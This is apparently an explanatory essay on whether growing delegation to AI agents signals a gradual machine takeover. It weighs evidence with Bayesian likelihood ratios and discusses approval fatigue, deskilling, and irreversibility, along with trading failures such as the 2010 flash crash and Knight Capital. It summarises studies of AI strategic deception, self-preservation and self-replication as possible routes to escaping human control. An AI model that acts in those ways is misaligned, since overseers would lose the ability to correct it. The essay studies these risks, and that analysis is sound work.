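Suppose instead she learns that organisations have repeatedly tried and failed to take decisions back from AI agents. She gives this a probability of 0.5 on the takeover path, because such failures might come only later, and 0.05 under ordinary automation. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability of the takeover path rises from 10% to about 53%.

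| Observation | Probability on the takeover path | Probability under ordinary automation | Likelihood ratio | Result from 1% | Result from 10% | Result from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation rises | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 1.1% | 11% | 53% |
| Delegation does not rise | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 25% |
| People repeatedly fail to take decisions back | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.2% | 53% | 91% |
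| People do not repeatedly fail | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |

The takeover path nearly requires rising delegation, but we would also expect delegation to rise without a takeover. A lack of growth in delegation would therefore be stronger evidence against that path than growth is for it. Political scientists call this kind of evidence a hoop test, because a hypothesis must jump through the hoop to remain under consideration. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a suspect, Simpson, carries a weapon that could have killed the victim. The weapon keeps him on the list of suspects but doesn't show that he used it.

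Repeated failure to take decisions back is closer to what Collier and Bennett call a smoking-gun test. We may not find such evidence even if the hypothesis is true, but if we do, it is hard to explain otherwise. In Bennett's own example, finding the evidence raises an explanation's probability from 40% to 73%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%.

Rising delegation moves the reader so little because she already expected it. Before looking, she thought there was an 86% chance that delegation would rise, taking both hypotheses into account. Her possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, must average to the 10% she started with. A very likely increase to 11% therefore balances an unlikely but larger drop to 3.6%.

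### What changes if the reader disputes the numbers

The starting probability is a personal judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant gave a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from the loss of human agency under business as usual, and 5% with pragmatic countermeasures. These are one person's estimates, not the panel's. A reader who starts at 1% would still think a takeover unlikely after learning of repeated failures, while one who starts at 50% would be nearly convinced. But learning that delegation has risen should barely change either reader's estimate.

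Someone who thinks rising delegation is strong evidence should dispute the 0.85. She might argue that firms exercising ordinary caution would not delegate so much so quickly, and lower the figure to 0.3. The ratio would then be about 3.2, and the probability would rise from 10% to 26%. To defend the 0.3, she would have to specify how much delegation, or how fast a rise, would be hard to explain by ordinary automation. Disputing the 0.95 would change little, because even if the takeover path made rising delegation certain, the probability would stay below 12%.

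A sceptic could dispute the 0.05 probability of repeated failure under ordinary automation. Organisations have often been stuck with old software for reasons unrelated to AI. If the probability of such failures under ordinary automation is 0.25 instead, they raise the probability of the takeover path only to 18%.

A third possibility is that the company that sells the cafés their purchasing agent gains the control that the cafés lose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a similar scenario, in which people delegate so much to AI tools from two companies that the companies' owners gain influence over what happens. Suppose the reader gives 10% to machine takeover, 10% to control by AI companies and 80% to ordinary automation. A company that wants to keep its customers will make it hard for them to leave, so she gives repeated failure a probability of 0.5 under company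 control as well. After observing the failures, she should give machine takeover and company control about 36% each. The failures are evidence that users have lost control, but they don't help her tell whether machines or other people have gained it.

Finally, it matters whether the observations are independent. If the reader treated rising delegation in ten industries as ten separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.12, her probability would rise from 10% to about 25%. But Bennett notes that a piece of evidence wholly determined by another adds nothing. If all ten industries delegated more because the same few AI models improved, she has learned little more than she would have from one.

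### Precondition, cause and part

When people call delegation an "early stage" of takeover, they may mean that a takeover requires it, that it makes a takeover more likely, or that a takeover has already begun. Each claim needs different evidence. A firm's debt can relate to default in the same three ways. A firm must borrow before it can default on a loan, but most borrowers repay. Borrowing can also help cause a default, if the firm has to borrow again to pay the interest. And a firm that has missed payments it has no means of making has already defaulted.

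If delegation is only a precondition for takeover, its growth is weak evidence, like passing a hoop test: takeover remains possible but is not confirmed. Even this applies only to the kinds of takeover that depend on delegation, which the ones Turing and Good described did not.

The causal claim requires a mechanism, and Tomašev and colleagues describe one in which people who receive too many requests to verify an agent's work begin to approve them by habit. They also warn that organisations may keep experts in the process only to take the blame, without meaningful control over the outcome. In both cases, delegation weakens the oversight that would make further delegation safe. To counter this, they suggest making approval require some mental effort.

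*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. If the teams are more efficient but their work departs from human values, they may still displace people who work alone. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value, even though a person is still involved in all of it. The argument depends on both conditions, since efficiency alone causes no such drift if the teams' work reflects people's values as well as unaided work does.

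Even if delegation causes takeover, learning that delegation has grown may not change anyone's estimate much. The reader who started at 10% presumably expected it to grow and took the likely effects into account. Growth beyond what she expected should raise her estimate, and so should evidence that the mechanism is working, such as reviewers catching fewer errors the longer they work with an agent. The causal claim matters more to someone deciding what to do, because if delegation is a cause, restricting it could make a takeover less likely, even where its growth is only weak evidence that one is coming.

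Delegation is already part of a takeover only if machines now determine some important outcome and people cannot take the decision back. Counting delegated decisions can't establish this. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without directly controlling AI systems. The cafés' purchasing at its final stage comes closer to being part of a takeover, but it would be a very small part and may never lead to anything larger.

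### Hindsight, small steps and predictions that cannot fail

One objection to calling anything an early stage is that people can recognise early stages only in hindsight. Historians know which events came before a revolution because they know that the revolution happened. Doctors, however, can call a tumour early-stage before they know the patient's outcome, because they have seen how such tumours developed in many other patients. Nobody has seen a society go through a machine takeover, so nobody can identify its stages this way.

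The objection still allows for evidence about the future, but people who believe in the takeover path have to say in advance what should come next. They might predict that over the next five years, firms will fail more often when they try to bring delegated work back to their staff. This prediction would be risky because the opposite could easily happen under ordinary automation.

A more worrying objection comes from *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which warns that human control might decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority. The paper cites earlier work on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation. That work calls for research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until researchers find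 them, a society could pass one without knowing it.

This objection is right about the danger. A likelihood ratio close to 1 means that an observation cannot distinguish the two paths, not that the world is on the safe one. If each step looks the same on both paths, watching the steps one at a time will never reveal the difference. The remedy is to measure what would accumulate. For the firm's debts, that is the total it owes compared with what it can repay, not the size of the latest loan. For delegation, it is the loss of recoverability, which one could track by estimating every year how long an organisation would take to become able to work without its agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests methods similar to time-series forecasting, which might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. But a series that recorded only how much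 people delegate would have the same weakness as the example above.

The opposite danger is a prediction that fits any trend in automation. Someone could take a factory's purchase of robots as a sign of takeover, and a halt in purchases as a sign that the machines are waiting. Such a prediction cannot fail, so no evidence can support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out a Bayesian approach in which evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Anyone who gives delegation a 0.95 probability of rising if the world is on a path to takeover leaves only 0.05 for its failure to rise, and must accept that a lasting stall would count against the takeover hypothesis.

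The same rule applies to sceptics. If they cite every successful shutdown as proof that people are in control but dismiss every failed one as an ordinary software problem, no outcome could disprove their prediction either.

### Two assessments from 2026

Published assessments cannot supply the missing numbers, but they help show which claims have evidence. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for active loss of control "weakly plausible". They looked for eight properties that an AI system might need to escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each of the 19 studies measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

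They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. They called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. They rated situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". Under stricter scoring, five of the six weakly plausible properties would become speculative, and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible.

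Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and they say it is not a probability estimate. They also did not combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody knows how the properties work together. The label therefore cannot replace the 10% in the worked example.

Their review also shows how hard it is to find evidence with a high likelihood ratio. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to meet this standard responsibly for the most dangerous properties, presumably because a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous. If so, we would lack strong evidence whether or not AI systems had these properties, so its absence is not very reassuring. The positive findings are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because the reviewers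 chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null results. Such a collection would include some alarming findings even if the properties were rare. The studies also covered models only up to mid-2025.

Uuk and colleagues left out the delegated and passive pathways, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes delegation. Its failure-mode analysis traces how AI might lead to human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment, and what would have to fail along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. "Dependence, temporary delegation, or a finite interruption of control" is not enough. They describe a sequence in which people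 would first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose the means of getting it back, but evidence for one step does not establish the next.

They also warn against looking only for disasters. They divide the total probability of a permanent catastrophe for humanity into two parts:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. A gradual loss of influence could belong to the second part, since it need not involve a disaster. Anyone who estimates the risk from disasters alone is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the second part is zero.

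The analysis gives no numerical estimates, and its standard for disempowerment is very demanding. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. By this standard, people who lost control for two centuries and then regained it would not have been permanently disempowered. Many people would still call those two centuries a machine takeover, so a lasting loss of control seems a better criterion than a permanent one. Under either criterion, it is reasonable to demand an explanation of what prevents recovery. It would take months before the café manager could do without her agent, but she could still hire and train three buyers. Anyone who cites her case as evidence of a lasting takeover would have to explain what prevents her from doing so.

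## What could make delegation hard to reverse?

Several things could stop the café manager from hiring and training new buyers, or undo the change afterwards. Rival chains might undercut her while she paid the extra wages. Her new buyers might get into the habit of approving whatever the agent proposed, or there might be nobody left to teach them. Psychologists described some of these obstacles decades before AI agents existed, while others are still predictions.

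### Competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push firms to hand over decisions to AI even if they would rather not. Once AI systems choose investments and suppliers better and faster than people do, a firm that insists on human checks will have higher costs than its rivals and react more slowly, so it will lose business until it drops the checks or closes. Its rivals can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. States face the same pressure, since a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't.

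This assumes that human checks cost more than they save. A check is worth making when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking one decision, *p* is the probability that the agent has made an error, *d* is the probability that the reviewer catches it, and *L* is the loss that the firm then avoids. Suppose checking an order costs the café chain 50 cents of a buyer's time, the agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong, the buyer catches 80% of the errors, and each would have cost $1,000. A check then saves 80 cents on average. If a better agent gets only one order in 2,000 wrong, the check saves 40 cents, and a chain that keeps checking loses 10 cents on every order.

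The figures are invented, but they illustrate when competition will put firms that check their agents' work at a disadvantage. The pressure to cut checks grows as agents improve and reviewers get tired, and it is strongest where the losses from errors fall on somebody else. Where errors are expensive for the firm, competition favours firms that check. The calculation also leaves out the value of keeping the buyers in practice by having them check orders. That practice is worth a great deal if the chain ever has to take the work back, but a manager who counts costs order by order won't see it.

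There is little direct evidence that competition already forces firms to give up control. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a commentary by the company executive Tony Bader, cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that put AI use at 8.7% of firms in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. But even a firm that uses AI only to draft emails counts as a user, and the figures don't show whether firms that kept people in charge did worse.

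In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. They found that the companies used it in very different ways, and concluded that employers have a good deal of choice. We would expect less variety if competition had already forced the companies into one pattern. But most of them were still working out what the technology was good for, while Kulveit and colleagues are predicting what will happen once it outperforms people at most work.

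### Approval out of habit

A firm can also lose its reviewers' judgement while keeping the reviewers. An agent is usually right, so the person checking it rarely finds a mistake and gradually stops looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about the people who supervise automated factories and aircraft.

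Bainbridge cited attention experiments that found even a highly motivated person can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Companies tried to keep operators alert by making them write down instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and does it faster, he can only say whether the result looks acceptable.

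Mitchell and colleagues say AI agents make this harder because the user has to follow a long series of plans and actions while also doing her own work. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, and users would then review even less carefully. This could happen without anyone intending it, though the paper presents it as a risk, not a measured effect.

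The agent may also influence the decision before anyone reviews it. In Bader's example, a recruiter picks from a shortlist that an AI system has ranked, so she never considers the people it left out. He adds that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from the system's recommendation. Aghion and Tirole's busy boss also kept her formal authority, but she could still decide to study the projects herself.

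Some evidence suggests that users don't stop paying attention when they delegate more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements of how people use agents, taken by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted them more often. One would hope for the same at the café chain's third stage, where the buyers stop approving every order and step in when something looks wrong. The interruptions show that users are watching, but not what proportion of the errors they catch, and Anthropic sells the agents it measured. Anthropic has also named approval fatigue as a weakness of confirmation prompts.

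Employers could plant errors to measure how many their reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss too many. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A few planted errors that reviewers know to expect would probably damage trust less, though workers may reasonably object to the surveillance.

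Habit alone shouldn't make delegation irreversible. A rested reviewer with fewer decisions to approve can start paying attention again if she can still recognize a mistake.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge doubted that operators could take back control well after leaving a plant to a computer for a long time. An experienced operator can bring a chemical plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots the target and keeps correcting. Skills fade without use, so after a long period of watching a computer run the plant, the experienced operator may handle it like a beginner. The operator will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for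 that.

The loss of manual skills may stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a company could automate, see no harm, and discover the problem only after those operators retired. Some operators resisted automation, and at one plant managers had to be present during the night shift to stop them from switching the process to manual.

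To keep operators from losing their skills, Lisanne Bainbridge suggested in "Ironies of Automation" that they run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or practice on a simulator, although a simulator can't prepare them for faults nobody has anticipated. Operators get less practice when the automation rarely fails, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

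Some of the best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps, which are growths in the bowel, on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors got worse without the software after working with it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). But the study was observational, so the patients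 may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last.

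A fall of 15 or 20% in the odds of detection would be consistent with both the Polish and Norwegian results. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian trial is also consistent with no fall, and it bears more directly on reversibility because the doctors stopped using the software. However, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

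Neither study tests the situation that worried Bainbridge. These doctors still handled the instrument and watched the screen in every examination, and the software only pointed things out to them. The cafés' buyers stopped buying altogether, and people in that position would probably lose more skill than the doctors did, but the colonoscopy results can't show how much more.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also mention early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. We can't tell from this evidence whether those people could still write a good essay without the model, which they would need to do to take the work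 back.

### Staff, records and equipment

People can relearn a skill if someone can teach them and they have a job that uses it. Kulveit and colleagues think both may disappear early, through what they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A firm that expects AI to take over some type of work stops training people for it. Students see this and choose other careers. A few years later, too few people are qualified, and the firm needs the AI system even if it works less well than expected.

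The job figures don't yet show that AI is reducing entry-level hiring. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors thought that higher interest rates and cutbacks by technology companies were more likely causes than automation. That is a good reason not to blame AI for the early part of the decline. But a firm that stopped training juniors because of interest rates will be just as short of experienced staff in ten years as one that stopped because of AI, and it may then be more willing to give the work to an agent.

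An organisation can lose its alternative to AI without dismissing any of its own staff. Armstrong and Shah describe how the hospital network Mass General Brigham tried sending recordings of patients' visits to an outside office, where medical professionals transcribed them and added billing codes. It then experimented with having an AI tool do this work and doctors check the notes. If hospitals everywhere switched to AI tools, such offices would close, and doctors who wanted to stop using the tools would have to write the notes themselves.

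Equipment matters for the same reason. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who had learned to work from computer displays might lose those displays in an emergency, so she thought it sensible to wire the most important instruments directly to the control room. She also noted that much depends on whether a process can stop. A factory may be able to shut down cheaply while people work out what went wrong, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The cafés were in between, because they could operate without the agent until they ran out of milk.

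Firms do reverse delegation to AI while they still have an alternative. McDonald's, working with IBM, tested automated order-taking at more than 100 drive-through restaurants in the United States, then ended the test in 2024 and had its staff take the orders again. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled its plan to cut 45 customer-service jobs that it had thought a new AI voice bot made unnecessary. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. The bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them.

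Both reversals were fairly easy because McDonald's still had employees taking orders at the counter every day and the bank reversed its decision within weeks. These cases are good evidence that firms take work back when delegation fails early, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a system had worked well for ten years and the people who used to do the job had moved on.

### When institutions no longer need people

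Kulveit and colleagues also give a more general reason why a whole society might be unable to regain control. They argue that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want partly because these institutions depend on people. People can influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the dependence has an effect even when nobody is trying to use it. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because someone needs her work. A government needs taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to obey it, so it can't treat either group too badly.

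AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work and their profits paid most of the taxes, a government would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens' education. An automated police force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People might still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make anyone respect the result. This could happen just because firms and governments keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, even if no machine wants power.

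Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can make one another worse, so a healthy state may not correct a failing economy, or the reverse. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both the law and public attitudes. Even when one institution does correct another, the problem may move elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

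| Premise | Evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer | Measured or forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century; historians link taxation and military service to political rights | The economic dependence is measured; its effect on how institutions treat people is an interpretation of history |
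| AI will replace most human participation | AI competes with people across many kinds of mental work, where earlier machines automated narrow tasks | Forecast |
| Institutions that need people less will serve them less | States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens | Observed in some states, then applied to AI by analogy |
| AI will pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively | Companies already optimise online content to be addictive | Forecast, with a precedent |
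| Failures in economy, culture and state reinforce one another | Corporate lobbying and state propaganda | Observed in particular cases, but not measured as a general tendency |
| People permanently lose the ability to influence outcomes | None yet | Forecast |

Much of the argument rests on the comparison with oil states, which show how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. It is an imperfect test, because the Norwegian government still taxes wages and needs Norwegian workers.

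*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed many people, those people would keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that people had so far delegated only a small share of economic choices to algorithms. Their scenario might also give little warning. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

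### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes this spread from progress in AI methods. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had reorganised the whole building around the new machines, which took a generation. Organisations that adopt AI must likewise change their procedures, training and legal arrangements, and they will move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

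Narayanan and Kapoor also think firms have a commercial reason to keep AI under control. A poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using, and regulators can add to the cost of those errors. This means they expect *L* in the earlier inequality to stay high for the firm that makes the decision. They think engineers can maintain control without a person approving every action, by limiting what a system has permission to do, monitoring it automatically and designing it to fail safely. As machines take over more tasks, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, much as factory workers went from lifting loads to operating cranes. In a follow-up guide later that year, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

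Armstrong and Shah's findings fit this account fairly well. Three years after the release of ChatGPT, the companies they studied were still trying to turn demonstrations into everyday practice. The most mature projects addressed problems that predated generative AI, and they often needed the support of people who knew the work. Employees were moving from doing tasks to supervising them, but the researchers found no consistent effect on how much skill the jobs required. Some tools reduced the skill needed, while others required as much as before or more.

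This is consistent with Bainbridge's view of where human work is going, but it leaves open whether the supervisors can do that work properly. Armstrong and Shah observe that supervising a nuclear plant is usually an interesting and well-paid job, while jobs watching automated factory machinery often pay badly and are hard to fill. Reviewing an AI system's output could become either kind of job. If it becomes tedious, the number of people employed to supervise AI will be a poor measure of how much control they have.

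Slow adoption gives firms and regulators time to notice mistakes while there are still people who can correct them. It gives less protection against the loss of skills that Bainbridge feared, because that loss would take a working lifetime. A company that adopts agents cautiously over twenty years may never have a bad year, and could still find that everyone who once did the work by hand has retired.

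## Have people kept control of automated trading and logistics?

Financial markets handed decisions to software earlier than most industries did, and the results are well documented because exchanges log every order and regulators investigate serious failures and publish their findings. The software in the two best-known failures used fixed rules and was much simpler than an AI agent, but it acted too fast for anyone to follow.

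### What a trading algorithm decides

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares in one company. If it offered them all at once, the price would fall before it had sold many. Its trader therefore gives the order to an algorithm, which splits it into small pieces and chooses when to offer each one, at what price and on which exchange. The trader still decides what to sell and how much, and usually sets a deadline and a lowest acceptable price. Market makers, which are firms that offer to buy and sell the same shares all day, delegate more. Their software sets both prices and may change them many times a second, while people choose the strategy, how much money the software may risk and when it must stop.

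EU law treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that this applies even if a trader has to approve every order. ESMA gives no percentage for the automated share of European trading, but says that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays". A percentage would be hard to interpret, because the definition covers orders for which software set only the timing as well as those for which it set everything.

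### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2:32 p.m. in New York on May 6, 2010, US share prices had fallen by about 4% that day amid bad economic and political news from Europe. A fund company then began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

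Earlier in the year, the fund had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. This time it chose an algorithm that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which usually hold positions only briefly, and they were soon selling the contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Such trading adds volume without adding lasting buyers. If volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a 9% rule triples the algorithm's sales from 1,800 to 5,400, even if all the extra trades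 are the same contracts changing hands.

At 2:45:28, trading in the E-mini stopped for five seconds. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contract trades, was set to pause the market when further sales would push the price down too far, so nobody there had to make that decision. Buyers returned after the pause and the price began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that this and its other automated controls had worked as designed.

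By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that people could check what was happening. Each firm that paused kept control of its own trading, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Sell orders then met stub quotes. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry trade association, describes these as placeholder prices that firms posted to meet their obligations as market makers and never expected to trade at. Boston Beer fell from $56 to as little as one cent and soon returned to $56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010).

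Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 if the price differed by at least 60% from the last price before 2:40. The SEC and CFTC counted more than 20,000 such trades, in over 300 securities. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the event, and it meant that a sale at half the normal price was not cancelled. The SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling trades a few months later.

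People still disagree about the cause. CME Group defended the fund's sales as genuine hedging and pointed out that they made up less than 5% of the selling during the steepest part of the fall. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by using software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. The market recovered within half an hour, but investigators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and no one outside the investigation heard of Sarao for nearly five years. People understood what the machines had done too late to intervene, as Wiener had warned.

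### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so any order meant for the new code would start Power Peg on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody had tested the function since, and it would now keep sending orders after that point.

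The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth received 212 small customer orders and began sending millions of orders to the exchanges.

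Senior staff at Knight soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders. The firm's monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from, and the system kept trading while they searched. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too.

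In the roughly 45 minutes before Knight stopped the orders, it made 4 million trades, buying or selling 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

The New York Stock Exchange undid very little of this. It found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76. The exchange cancelled trades in it at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. The law firm CMS (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, as saying that the rules introduced after the flash crash had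 helped to limit the damage. The rules did less to protect Knight, which needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the next year.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the system in the first minute, but they had no written procedure for such an emergency and tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. In terms of the four questions about control, Knight could stop the system and do without it, but its staff did not understand what was happening soon enough to use that power.

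### Limits, halts and kill functions

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. Their chief executives must also certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

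In a briefing, ESMA (2026) distinguishes two kinds of limit that a firm can place on orders before they reach the market. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't lift it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. ESMA also wants firms to check the total of all the small orders an algorithm sends to carry out a large one, because the algorithm might get stuck in a loop, as Knight's did. The briefing isn't binding, but it explains rules that are, and ESMA published it because national regulators had been applying those rules differently.

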